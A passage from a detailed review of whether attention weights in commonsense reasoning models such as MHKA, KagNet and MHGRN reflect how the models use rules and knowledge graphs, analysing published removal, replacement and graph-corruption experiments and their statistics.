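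A head in the smaller version of BERT has 64 dimensions. MHKA's heads would have 256 in the standard design, so the proof applies when there are at least 258 rule tokens. Jordan's 23 rules per hypothesis probably come to fewer than 200 tokens, so the proof would not apply to many αNLI questions. It may apply to some CIP questions, which contain more sentences and therefore more rules.

Near-duplicate rules cause almost the same problem in shorter lists. If several rules contain "to have fun" and have nearly the same vectors, the model can shift weight from one to another with almost no effect on the blend. It therefore makes sense to group such rules and add up their weights before comparing them with the others.

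Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removes the peak at the separator tokens, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vectors. But effective attention can be negative, so its values are no longer shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a corrected version whose values add up to 1.

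One reasonable objection to the proof, similar to the one Wiegreffe and Pinter made against Jain and Wallace, is that a trained model computes only one set of weights for a given input. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore uses a stricter definition, which counts alternative weights only if the head could have computed them. The existence of other weights shows that a difference between two weights may have no effect, which is a good reason to test a rule by removing it. This doesn't mean that the actual weights are misleading.

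### Rules that absorb other rules

Because MHKA encodes all the rules as one sequence, a weight on one rule may partly be a weight on information from earlier rules.

Brunner and colleagues measured this kind of mixing in BERT by using gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each vector. After one layer, the median contribution of a token to its own vector was 30.6%. It fell to 14.4% after six layers and 10.7% after twelve. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the original one in 30% of cases.

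Brunner and colleagues could still identify 93% of the input tokens from the vectors in the last layer, and most of the information added to those vectors came from nearby words. A vector can therefore remain recognisable as "happy" while also containing information about who is happy and why.

MHKA's knowledge encoder has only four layers, and Paul and Frank trained it differently from BERT, so these percentages are a rough guide at best. It also mixes information in only one direction, from earlier rules to later ones. For example, if the useful rule about people getting splashed comes just before "others want to have fun", a model that attends to the rule about fun may be picking up information about the splash.

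Deleting a rule from the list before the encoder runs would remove this information, but setting the rule's weight to zero, as Serrano and Smith did with sentences, would not, because later rules would still carry it. Comparing the two results would show how much information had spread. Changing the order of the rules is another useful test. If the weight stays with a position in the list instead of following the rule, it depends little on the rule's content.

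The cleanest solution is to encode each rule separately, as Mihaylov and Frank did with facts in 2018. Serrano and Smith's results suggest that this would make the weights more informative, since attention did best in their models that encoded words without context. The encoder could no longer combine rules, but the layers of the reasoning cell still could.

### How MHKA differs from the recurrent classifiers

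In the recurrent classifiers, the final layer's input comes entirely from the attention-weighted blend. MHKA almost certainly has a residual path that lets the story bypass the attention over rules, so its attention weights are weaker evidence of influence than those of the recurrent classifiers. Shuffling MHKA's weights might change very little simply because RoBERTa-Large already answers most αNLI questions correctly without rules.

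The classifiers also have a single set of weights per attention layer, while MHKA has four heads in each of four layers. Different heads may give the most weight to different rules, and the heads may not be equally important. Brunner and colleagues cite two 2019 studies which found that only a few of BERT's heads have much effect on its output. A rule weighted heavily by one influential head could matter more than a rule weighted heavily by three heads that have little effect.

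A low weight in one layer doesn't prove that a rule didn't matter, because a rule can also affect the answer indirectly when the model has several layers. In Daniel's story, someone who looked only at the last layer might see the rule about making money and miss the rule about needing money that led the model to it.

Some objections apply less to MHKA. Its list of rules is short compared with a hospital record of 2,000 tokens, so there are fewer ways to rearrange the weights without changing the prediction. Rules are also easier to remove than words. Deleting a word from a review can leave a broken sentence unlike anything the model saw in training, but deleting a rule only makes the list slightly shorter. MHKA is therefore hard to understand from its weights, but removing rules is a convenient way to test whether it relied on the ones with high weights.

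### Do such explanations help people?

Even a faithful explanation may not help people much. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 psychology students, who saw the predictions of a network that classifies bird images. One group saw no explanations, and eight other groups each saw a different kind of explanation. Akula and Zhu then asked the participants to judge when the network would be right or wrong. They call a person's ability to do this "reliance", which is different from a model's reliance on a rule.

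Participants who saw maps highlighting the important parts of an image did no better than those who saw no explanation. Explanations that identified concepts that influenced the prediction, such as stripes for a zebra, helped significantly, as did explanations that showed what would have to change for the network to give a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the highlighting methods between 1.5 and 2.1 and the alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

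The paper's title is much broader than its evidence. Akula and Zhu describe the maps as attention-based, but none of the five methods displays a transformer's attention weights. Four use the network's internal activations, gradients or relevance scores, and the fifth measures the effect of changing parts of the image. The study therefore shows that highlighting parts of an image may not help people predict a classifier's behavior, but it can't show whether a list of weighted rules would help them predict MHKA's.

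Rules may do better than highlighted patches of a bird, because a rule like "Dotty calls friends, so Dotty feels happy" is a complete thought. But this could also make a misleading weight more convincing. A similar study could show people MHKA's highest-weighted rules and ask them to predict its answer after one of those rules changes. A second group should see randomly chosen rules, to test whether the weights help beyond the effect of seeing any sensible-looking rules.

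### Where the debate stands

The disagreement has continued, partly because the answer varies between tasks. According to Chaszczewicz, Vashishth and colleagues argued in 2019 that the early critics had tested too narrow a range of tasks, and that attention explains more in others. Other researchers have tried to modify attention so that it better reflects a model's decisions. Chaszczewicz concludes that attention offers no guarantees as a general-purpose explanation. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022), a survey since updated to cover papers up to 2025, still describes the question as a matter of debate.

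*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests whether current language models follow instructions not to use a particular word, which they sometimes violate. Where the pull towards the forbidden word was strongest, the model gave the word's mention in the instruction an average attention weight of 0.011 when it used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal, which shows where information can flow but not whether the model uses it.

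*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of text inserted while a model is struggling, and measures how often the model then gives up. Only one kind changed that rate. The kind that received the most attention did not, and neither did one that received almost the same attention as the effective kind. Attention seemed to increase with how surprising the words were. This suggests another reason for caution with COMET's rules, since an odd one, such as the dog wanting to clean up the mess, might attract attention just because it is odd.

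Both results are averages, which could hide a few heads that do distinguish success from failure, and the second paper measured attention in only 36 matched cases and one layer. Even so, the two results make it hard to defend the view that more attention means more influence, and they come from models much closer to today's than the recurrent classifiers of 2019. Some researchers now combine attention with removal tests. AT2, for example, removes parts of the input, measures the effects, and uses them to learn how much each attention head should count.

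## What happens when the rules people judged relevant are removed or reversed?

Editing the rules is a more direct test of whether MHKA relies on them than reading its attention weights. If the answer changes, the edited rules affected it, whichever heads and layers were involved.

Paul and Frank edited the rules in several ways without retraining the model, and concluded that the results "confirm the reasoning capacity of our model". The results show that the model uses its rules, at least on difficult questions, but a model that only matches words could have produced the same results.

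These experiments remove or reverse rules that annotators graded as relevant, so they test whether the model relies on the rules people find relevant. Testing whether it relies on the rules with the highest attention weights would require deleting those rules instead.

### The edits and their results

The main experiment uses the 100 development questions that RoBERTa-Large got wrong and whose rules the annotators had graded. In one version, Paul and Frank removed the irrelevant rules. In another, they removed the relevant and partly relevant ones. In the third, they kept all the rules but altered a random selection of the relevant ones by hand. In rules about feelings, they replaced the person's feeling with a wrong one from ATOMIC. For other relation types, they used antonyms, so that, for example, someone who wanted to be nice now wanted to be mean. They don't report how many rules they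 altered per question.

The table gives their results, along with two columns derived from them.

| Rules given to MHKA | Accuracy on all 100 | Still correct, of the first 56 | Newly correct, of the other 44 (derived) | Answers changed (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 56.2% | 56 | – | – |
| Irrelevant rules removed | 57.6% | 54 | about 4 | about 6 |
| Relevant and partly relevant rules removed | 49.4% | 20 | about 29 | about 65 |
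| Some relevant rules replaced | 45.05% | 18 | about 27 | about 65 |

Each αNLI question has only two options, so a wrong answer that changes becomes right. Without the relevant and partly relevant rules, the model answers about 49 questions correctly. Only 20 of these are among the 56 it answered correctly before, so 36 answers went from right to wrong. The other 29 or so correct answers must come from the 44 questions it had got wrong.

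These counts are approximate. The 56, 54, 20 and 18 are whole numbers of questions, but an accuracy of 56.2% on 100 questions must be an average over several runs. The five training runs that Paul and Frank use elsewhere could explain the first three accuracies but not the fourth, 45.05%, because an average over five runs on 100 questions is always a multiple of 0.2 percentage points.

### Many answers change, but accuracy falls little

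The fall from 56 correct answers to 20 is less dramatic than it looks, because the count covers only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so any disturbance would lower it. Guessing would leave about 28 correct. The count also leaves out the 29 or so errors that became correct.

Accuracy on all 100 questions reflects changes in both directions and gives only weak evidence of harm. If changes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 36 to 29 would occur nearly half the time, and one at least as uneven as the 38 to 27 after replacement would occur about one time in five. Paul and Frank call both drops in accuracy important, but with this many changed answers, 100 questions are too few to establish a real drop.

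Removing rules can show that the model's answers depend on them. About 65 of 100 answers changed when the relevant and partly relevant rules were removed, compared with about six when the irrelevant rules were removed.

It is less clear what the model does once those rules are gone. The table compares the result with three simple possibilities.

| What the model might do without the relevant rules | Still correct, of 56 | Newly correct, of 44 | Accuracy |
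|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its answers | 56 | 0 | 56% |
| Return to RoBERTa's answers | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Guess | 28 | 22 | 50% |
| Reported result | 20 | about 29 | 49.4% |

The second row follows from the choice of questions, since RoBERTa had got all 100 wrong. We would also expect it if the relevant rules had been correcting RoBERTa's errors. Removing the rules would bring those errors back, and the 44 questions that MHKA had also got wrong would stay wrong. The 29 new correct answers don't fit this explanation.

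After removal, the model is about as accurate as guessing. However, guessing would change about 50 answers, and would change 65 or more less than 1% of the time, so the model seems to have switched sides more often than a guesser would. This may be because removal shortens the favoured hypothesis's list of rules more than the other's, and the model penalises short lists. Checking this would require the model's answer to each question and the number of rules removed from each hypothesis.

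### Questions chosen because RoBERTa failed

The choice of questions also makes MHKA's starting score of 56 hard to interpret. MHKA solved more than half of the questions RoBERTa had failed, but this may not all be due to the rules, because a second copy of RoBERTa, trained without rules from a different random starting point, would have solved some of them too.

*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on a task in which a model picks one of three answers for how one sentence relates to another. Two copies of BERT-Large that differed only in the randomness of their final training gave different answers to 8.6% of questions. Their overall accuracies were nearly the same because each copy was right on about the same number of the disputed questions.

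If two equally accurate copies of RoBERTa-Large disagreed as often on αNLI, the second would correct the first on about 4.3% of all questions. RoBERTa gets about 15% of the development set wrong, so the second copy would correct around 29 of every 100 errors. This estimate is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it suggests that perhaps half of the 56 successes would have occurred without any rules.

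MHKA's own scores suggest the same thing. RoBERTa-Large gets about 229 of the 1,532 development questions wrong. If MHKA corrects 56% of them, as it did in the sample, it gains about 128 correct answers. But its average accuracy on the development set is only 2.4 points higher, or about 36 questions, so it must also get about 92 questions wrong that RoBERTa-Large got right, roughly five new errors for every seven it corrects.

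A sample of RoBERTa's failures contains the corrections but none of the new errors. It probably also contains many close decisions, in which a small disturbance can change the answer. This may be one reason so many answers changed. But removing the irrelevant rules left 54 of the 56 correct answers unchanged, so not every edit has this effect.

A random sample of questions would avoid the problem. Zhong and colleagues also recommend publishing a model's answer to each question along with the model. With the answers from all five runs, Paul and Frank could have started from questions that RoBERTa consistently gets wrong, where a correct answer from MHKA is less likely to be luck.

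### How many rules each edit removed

Removing relevant rules also did more damage because it removed more rules. By the annotators' grades, it removed about twice as many as the other edit across the 100 questions. For the 56 questions that MHKA initially answered correctly, the grades in Paul's dissertation imply a ratio of about four to one. If a hypothesis came with 23 rules, as in Jordan's story, removing the relevant ones would eliminate about 19, and the other edit would eliminate about four. These figures are rough because the two sets of grades are hard to reconcile.

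The number of rules removed probably doesn't fully explain why one edit changed more answers than the other. That edit removed two to four times as many rules but changed about 11 times as many answers. But the number of changed answers need not rise in proportion to the number of rules removed, because overlapping rules can substitute for each other until nearly all of them are gone.

The experiment lacks a comparison that removes the same number of randomly chosen rules from each question. The lists left for each question would then be the same length, so any difference in results would come from which rules were removed.

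Replacement is a better experiment in this respect because the list keeps its length. Paul and Frank altered only some of the relevant rules, so they changed no more than about a fifth of all the rules. Yet about as many answers changed as when two thirds of the rules were missing. This is the best evidence in the paper that the model responds to the content of its rules and not only to their number. The experiment still needs a control, such as replacing equally many irrelevant rules with their opposites. If that also changed 65 answers, the model would be reacting to odd rules in general.

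### The whole development set

Paul and Frank also removed rules from all 1,532 development questions. No one had graded the rules for most of these questions, so they removed whole relation types instead. They chose the six types that the annotators had most often needed when writing their own rules.

| Rules given to MHKA | Accuracy | Net loss in questions |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 87.85% | – |
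| Six most relevant relation types removed | 85.4% | about 38 |
| Rules removed at random | 86.9% | about 15 |

RoBERTa-Large without any rules averages 85.06% on the same questions, so removing the six types cancels nearly all of MHKA's advantage, as expected if the advantage comes from those rules. The result is also evidence against MHKA doing better only because of its extra layers, since those layers are still there. But MHKA was trained with these rules, and a copy trained without them might have scored higher than 85.4%.

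The comparison with random removal is much weaker. Removing six of the nine types would take out 22 of the 32 rules in Jordan's story, including the one about others getting splashed with water. Paul and Frank don't report how many rules they removed at random. If the loss were proportional to the number removed, taking out about 26% of the rules at random would lower the score by 0.95 points, exactly the reported drop. The small drop may only mean that they removed few rules, though they take it as a sign of robustness.

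A fair comparison would be easy to run because there are only 84 ways to choose six relation types out of nine, and testing each one requires no retraining. If the annotators' six did more damage than nearly all the other choices, that would be good evidence that the model relies on the kinds of rules people consider important.

The starting score of 87.85% also slightly overstates the model's accuracy. It comes from the best combination of heads and layers in Paul's comparison, while the average over five runs is 87.44%. Choosing a model by its score on these questions favours one that did well on them partly by chance, and any disturbance would tend to remove some of that chance gain.

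Removing the six rule types changed at most 26.75% of the model's answers on the development set. The model got 12.15% of questions wrong before the removal and 14.6% wrong afterwards, and a changed answer must be wrong at least one of those times. So for at least 73% of questions, the model gave the same answer without most of its rules. This is understandable because RoBERTa can answer most of these questions alone. But someone inspecting the weights on those six types for a typical question would probably be looking at rules that the answer didn't depend on.

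### Input the model wasn't trained on

A model can also respond strangely to missing rules because it has never seen a list with rules removed. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure how much a word matters, a researcher replaces it with a marker for a missing word and compares the model's predictions before and after. But the model never saw that marker during training on the task. Its prediction for the marker depends largely on choices its designers made and on the random numbers it started with, so the word's measured importance does too.

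They accept that removing the word did change this particular trained model's prediction. By the same logic, MHKA's changed answers do show that it relies on the rules, but why they changed is uncertain. The model may have learned to treat those rules as evidence, or it may be responding haphazardly to a list unlike any it was trained on, in which case an accuracy of 49.4% would be unsurprising.

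Removing words can look much less damaging when a model has been trained on incomplete text. Hase and colleagues trained some models on extra copies of each example with at least half of the words missing. This reduced accuracy on complete text by only 0.7 points on average and improved accuracy on incomplete text by up to 22.9 points. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they also searched for the words whose removal would hurt each model most. Removing those words lowered an ordinary model's confidence by about 73 points on average, compared with 48 for a model trained on incomplete text.

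How far this applies to MHKA depends on the edit. The number of rules already varies in normal use: COMET supplied only five for the sentence about Jordan's dog splashing the porch and nine for each of the others. A list missing one or two rules should therefore not be unusual, but a list with no relevant rules is probably rare, and one without six of the nine relation types would be rarer still. Replacing rules keeps the usual length and format, so it is less open to this objection. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) similarly proposes judging explanations by editing the input instead of erasing parts of it. It reports that this method agreed better with known correct explanations than existing measures did.

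A recent definition of faithfulness includes this concern. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, require two things of an explanation that assigns scores to parts of a model's input:

1. Agreement: the scores predict what happens when someone changes those parts, within a stated margin of error.
2. Validity: the changes are of a kind that the model was trained to handle.

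They also trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet these conditions. During training, it learns to restore text with anywhere from none to all of its words masked, so a missing word is a normal input.

MHKA's attention weights have not been shown to meet either condition. Checking agreement would require comparing each rule's weight with the effect of deleting that rule. For validity, MHKA would need training on incomplete or altered rule lists, and Paul and Frank describe no such training.

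*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) describes a method, developed for words, that could fix this. During training, the method leaves half of each batch intact and masks a random share of the words in the other half, between 0% and 100%. After training, it masks the words that an explanation ranks as important in steps, recalculating importance each time. The explanation counts as faithful only if performance falls further than it does when the same share of words is masked at random. A statistical test checks that the masked text still resembles the model's training data.

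The same training would work with whole rules. It would also make the model familiar with an empty list, allowing a much better comparison of MHKA with and without its rules. A check that needs no new training would be to make the same edits in all five existing copies of MHKA. If the copies changed their answers on the same questions, they had probably learned a common response to the rules, but if the questions differed from copy to copy, the response would be mostly accidental.

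### Why a reversed rule doesn't settle the matter

If replacing relevant rules reliably lowered MHKA's accuracy under all these controls, this would show that the model uses the content of the rules, but not that it reasons with them. Changing "happy" to "sad", or "nice" to "mean", would also mislead a model that only matches sentiment words.

Models can often pick the right ending to a short story from surface cues alone. In *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019), models that saw the two endings of each *Story Cloze* question but not the story scored 75.9% and 80.6% on the original test, where guessing gives 50%, and 69.1% on a revised version.

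A simple baseline would show how much of MHKA's result matching alone could explain. *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016), which introduced *Story Cloze*, includes a program that rates each sentence's sentiment from 1 to 5 and picks the ending closest to the mood of the story. A version for MHKA's questions could rate the rules instead and pick the hypothesis whose rules best match the mood of the second observation. Running it on the original and edited lists would show how far accuracy falls for a system that doesn't reason. If it fell as far as MHKA's, the replacement experiment would give no reason to think that MHKA reasons rather than matches.

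Following a reversed rule isn't always sensible, either. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) takes questions that current language models answer correctly from their own knowledge and adds a wrong fact to the prompt. Accuracy fell to 8.2% for a Qwen model, which mostly copied the wrong fact, and to 12.0% for a Llama model, which mostly declined to answer. Qwen clearly used the added fact, but copying it takes little reasoning.

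### Edits that separate meaning from word matching

Changing who is happy, or adding an irrelevant cheerful rule, would help show whether a model is reasoning or matching words. The table gives stricter versions of these two edits and adds two more. Its rules are invented, except for the original ones about Larry and the pool.

| Edit | If the model follows meaning | If it matches words |
|---|---|---|
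| Change "Dotty feels happy, her friends feel tired" to "Dotty feels tired, her friends feel happy" | Support for the phone call falls | Little change |
| Change "He gained 20 pounds because he wanted to lose weight" to "He gained 20 pounds, so he wants to lose weight" | Support for the weight gain rises | Little change |
| Change "others get splashed with water" to "others avoid getting splashed with water" | Support for the dog jumping into the pool falls | Little change |
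| Add "the shopkeeper feels happy" to the rules for the bad food | No more effect than adding "the shopkeeper wipes the counter" | More support for the bad food than the neutral rule gives |

The first edit swaps two feelings, so both lists contain the same words. A system that only counts cheerful words can't tell the lists apart, but people can. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) points out that readers can work out from grammar alone who pushed whom in "the chef was pushed by the painter", although either person could plausibly have pushed the other. People may need to think about it, so the annotators should answer the edited questions too.

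The edit to Larry's rule is useful because it makes a false rule true. Other edits could lower support simply by confusing the model, but confusion is unlikely to raise support for the right answer consistently. In ATOMIC's format, the edit changes only the relation type, from what Larry intended to what he wants next.

The neutral rule in the last row is necessary because any added text can change a model's answers. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave language models extra passages along with questions they could already answer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 64 points of accuracy when the passages were noisy, and 57 when they included the right information. The two losses were not significantly different statistically, so most of the loss came from having any extra text at all. If an irrelevant cheerful rule changed MHKA's answer about Dotty, that would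 show sensitivity to sentiment only if the cheerful rule had more effect than the neutral one.

These experiments would need more than 100 questions. If 65% of answers changed, accuracy on 100 questions would have to fall by about 16 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 questions, a fall of about five points would be enough.

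## Do models that attend over knowledge graphs use the knowledge as a person would?

Editing experiments can be much larger when models take their knowledge from a graph. A knowledge graph stores every fact in the same form, as two concepts and a relation, such as (child, at location, classroom), so a program can corrupt all the facts without an annotator's help. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) corrupted ConceptNet this way and tested models that answer commonsense questions by attending over it. Simple corruption removed all of the models' gain from the graph on one dataset and almost none of it on the other.

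### How a path becomes an explanation

*KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) scores each answer option by how it connects to the question. A program finds the concepts in the question and the option, then searches ConceptNet for paths of up to three links between them. KagNet turns each path into a vector, attends over the paths between each pair of concepts, and then attends over the pairs to compute the option's score.

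Lin and colleagues say that these attention scores make the model transparent and help users trust its inferences. Their evidence is one worked example in which the top paths look relevant. They also found that accuracy fell from 57.16% to 56.05% without attention over paths. This shows that the attention helps KagNet answer questions, but not that the top path is the reason for an answer.

Relation networks are a simpler design that originally used only direct links between question and answer concepts. MHGRN, the multi-hop graph relation network that Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, handles longer paths cheaply. In one of their examples, about a child sitting at a desk, a path leads from "child" to "classroom" (at location) and on to the answer, "schoolroom" (synonym). The attention weight on a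 path is proportional to

exp( f(start) + Σ δ(relation) + Σ τ(relation, next relation) + g(end) ).

The formula uses only the types of the start and end concepts, meaning whether each appears in the question, in the answer, or in neither. The terms f, δ and g also depend on the text of the question and option. The term τ lets the model give less weight to sequences that make little sense, such as "at location" followed by "capable of".

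The formula for a path's weight doesn't include the concepts themselves. If "child" also led to "schoolroom" through some other concept by the same two relations, that path would get the same weight. The vector that MHGRN passes along a path depends on the starting concept and the relations, but not on the concepts in between. So "classroom", which makes the path convincing to a reader, affects neither the weight nor the vector.

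MHGRN explains an answer by picking the answer concept with the most weight, then the path length with the most weight, then the best path of that length to that concept. Feng and colleagues show two examples, both with correct answers and sensible paths. As in MHKA, the model can score an option from the text without using the knowledge, because it computes the final score from the graph's vector joined to a vector for the question and option.

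### Corrupting every fact

Raman and colleagues trained a relation network and MHGRN with the original ConceptNet, froze them so that they couldn't adapt, and then changed every fact. Both models used BERT-Base to read the text. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four. There were five kinds of change:

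- Relation swapping: two randomly chosen facts exchange relations.
- Relation replacement: a fact gets the relation that a scoring program considers least likely for its two concepts.
- Edge rewiring: a fact's second concept is exchanged for one that had no link to the first.
- Edge deletion: only ten facts remain in the whole graph.
- Learned policy: a program trained by reinforcement learning picks new relations from among the least likely ones. Its reward is higher when the model's predictions are closer to the correct answers.

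They measured similarity to the original graph in three ways. The first is the average plausibility of the facts, as scored by a program trained to recognise real ones. The second compares how many links each concept has, and the third compares how tightly each concept's neighbours are linked to each other.

The table gives the results for MHGRN. In the last row, the graph stays intact, but zeros replace the vector that MHGRN computes from it.

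| Graph used in the test | Plausibility of facts (CommonsenseQA) | CommonsenseQA accuracy | OpenBookQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (separate text-only model) | – | 53.41% | 62.00% |
| Original | 0.940 | 57.21% | 68.00% |
| Relations swapped | 0.831 | 53.42% | 67.30% |
| Relations replaced | 0.329 | 52.22% | 67.60% |
| Edges rewired | 0.505 | 52.22% | 67.00% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 0.933 | 51.00% | 67.60% |
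| Learned policy | 0.314 | 55.52% | 67.70% |
| Graph vector set to zero | – | 53.99% | 66.40% |

The plausibility score is a poor measure of how much knowledge is left. Deleting nearly the whole graph barely lowers it, because the ten remaining facts are real. The two structural measures are low for every change on both datasets (0.16 or less, where 1 means identical), partly because they add up small differences over a very large number of concepts. They don't distinguish mild from severe damage very well.

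### What the two datasets show

Raman and colleagues conclude that the models don't use the graph as people do, since a model that did should get worse when the graph stops making sense. On CommonsenseQA, however, the models did get worse. The original graph added 3.80 points to MHGRN's accuracy, and each of the four simple changes removed the whole gain. The relation network behaved similarly. These results suggest that the graph's content mattered. A person given a nonsensical graph would probably ignore it and answer from memory, which would also return accuracy to its level without the graph.

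(The CommonsenseQA figures have one oddity. Four of the eight results for simple changes, across both models, are exactly 53.42%, which is surprising for averages over three runs. Small differences between the changes are therefore best ignored.)

The case against the models on CommonsenseQA rests on the learned policy, which kept a little over half of the gain even though its facts were the least plausible of all. But the policy was rewarded for keeping the answers right, so it may have added useful information to the graph by choosing labels that seem like nonsense to people but push the frozen model towards correct answers. Raman and colleagues also note that some relations in ConceptNet are wrong, so a change can accidentally correct them.

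If the policy did put useful signal back into the graph, its result is still evidence that the model doesn't interpret relations as people do, because a false statement helped it as a true one would, but it isn't evidence that the graph's content is irrelevant. One could test this explanation by giving the altered graph to a second copy of MHGRN, trained from a different random starting point. If the gain disappeared, the policy had probably exploited quirks of the first copy.

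OpenBookQA is a stronger case because simple changes to the graph are enough, without a clever policy. MHGRN gains six points from the graph, or about 30 of the 500 test questions. It loses about two of those 30 when every relation is replaced with an unlikely one, and about two when all but ten facts are deleted. Ten ConceptNet facts can't contain the knowledge needed to answer 30 science questions.

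In the last row of the table, the graph's vector is set to zero, and MHGRN still scores 66.40%, 4.4 points above the text-only model. So nearly three quarters of the graph's apparent benefit remains when no information from the graph reaches the answer. Training with a graph may have changed how BERT processes the text, or this training run may have produced a better BERT by chance. Chance could explain much of the gain, since accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.37 points when Feng and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on OpenBookQA without a graph.

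MHGRN therefore seems to make little use of the graph on OpenBookQA, which is a simpler finding than that it uses the graph in a way a person wouldn't. This finding also shows why MHKA needed a control with blank or random rules.

MHGRN scored higher with the altered graphs than with the zero vector, probably because its training included some sparse graphs but never a vector of zeros. Raman and colleagues argue instead that the altered graphs contain useful information. This can't be right for the graph with ten facts, since MHGRN scored as well with it as with the graph whose relations were replaced.

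### Can people use the paths?

Raman and colleagues also asked people to judge MHGRN's explanations. For each dataset and each version of the graph (the original and the learned policy's), they sampled 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. For every answer option, they took the path with the most attention. Three people rated whether the path made sense (readability) and whether it was relevant to the question and that option (usability), and the majority decided.

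| Paths from | CommonsenseQA readability | CommonsenseQA usability | OpenBookQA readability | OpenBookQA usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Learned policy's graph | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

Usability of about 0.1 is very low on a scale from 0 to 1. The paths from the original graph were rated hardly more useful than those from the corrupted one, and slightly less useful on CommonsenseQA.

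However, the ratings cover the wrong options as well as the right one. If a rater considered a path useful only when it supported the correct answer, a perfect explainer would score 0.20 on CommonsenseQA and 0.25 on OpenBookQA. A usability of 0.081 or 0.111 would still be poor, but not as bad as it first appears. Separate figures for the right options would have resolved this ambiguity.

The raters also agreed only slightly, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.19, compared with 0.62 for Paul and Frank's two annotators. One published example adds to the doubt because it includes a usability score of 2.0, which is outside the rating scale. The score is for the original graph's path from "print" to its antonym "handwritten", in a question about James, who chose not to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal.

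Raman and colleagues write that MHGRN successfully used all these paths while people struggled to. But the study shows only that the model's answers were right, and BERT gets more than half of CommonsenseQA right without a graph. A path can receive the most attention on a question the model could have answered from the text alone. The study is reasonable evidence that the explanations are implausible, but it doesn't test whether they are faithful.

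### Counting links

A model that doesn't need sensible paths may be using something much simpler. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, looked for it by pruning KagNet, MHGRN and a later model, QA-GNN, to see which parts they could remove without losing accuracy. They could remove the vectors that represent the concepts, but the parts that encode the types of links were hard to remove.

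They then built a model that does little more than count. A small network assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each kind of link, defined by its relation and the types of the two concepts it connects. The model sums these numbers along the graph in two rounds and adds the total to the score from the text. It never receives the concepts' meanings through the graph, and it has about 3,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph module. A simpler version counts how often each kind of link occurs and feeds the counts to a small network.

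| Added to RoBERTa-Large | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.69% | 64.80% |
| KagNet | 69.01% | – |
| MHGRN | 71.11% | 66.85% |
| QA-GNN | 73.41% | 67.80% |
| Plain count | 74.13% | – |
| Soft count | 74.48% | 70.33% |

The counting models' lead over QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA is about the size of the variation between runs, but they clearly do no worse than the elaborate models. An invented example shows why counting could work. Suppose ConceptNet places both a child and a desk in a schoolroom, but only a desk in an office building. The schoolroom then gets more location links and a higher score. The answer is sensible, and a path from "child" to "schoolroom" would look like a good explanation, but the model has only counted more links for one option than for the other.

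Counting also fits the CommonsenseQA results of Raman and colleagues. Swapping or replacing relations changes the number of links of each kind, so a model that only counted links would lose accuracy too. The drop shows that the model uses what is in the graph, but not that it follows a path from one fact to the next. Raman and colleagues also found that for RippleNet, a film recommendation system, even the kind of link didn't matter. Swapping all the relations left its score unchanged at 97.46 out of 100, while deleting nearly all the links lowered it to 90.22.

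Wang and colleagues showed that counting is enough to match these models on two datasets, but this doesn't prove that MHGRN or QA-GNN counts. CommonsenseQA may also favour models that count, since its questions were written from ConceptNet's concepts. But OpenBookQA's questions weren't, and the soft count did best there too.

*QA-GNN* (2021) provides some evidence that these models do use the knowledge as a person would. Adding a negation to a question or changing its topic changed the model's attention weights and answer accordingly. On questions containing a negation, which Lin and colleagues list among KagNet's failures, QA-GNN beat RoBERTa by 4.6 points, while KagNet and MHGRN beat it by only 0.6. QA-GNN's gain fell to 0.9 points when the question's text was no longer connected to the graph inside the model. But these experiments edit the question and leave the facts unchanged, so they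 show that the model responds to the text but are much weaker evidence that it would notice a false fact.

### The same graph as a vector and as text

Newer systems pass graphs to large language models, and some supply the same facts both as text and as a vector computed by a graph network, which lets researchers compare the two forms inside one model. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in G-Retriever, a system built on the language model Llama-2-7B.

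On ExplaGraphs, a commonsense dataset, G-Retriever scored 85.56%. Replacing the vector with one computed from another question's graph lowered the score by 1.08 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Removing the text lowered it by 19 points, and by 29 and 51 points on two other datasets. The vectors were almost identical for every graph, and a version trained with a constant vector also scored 85.56%.

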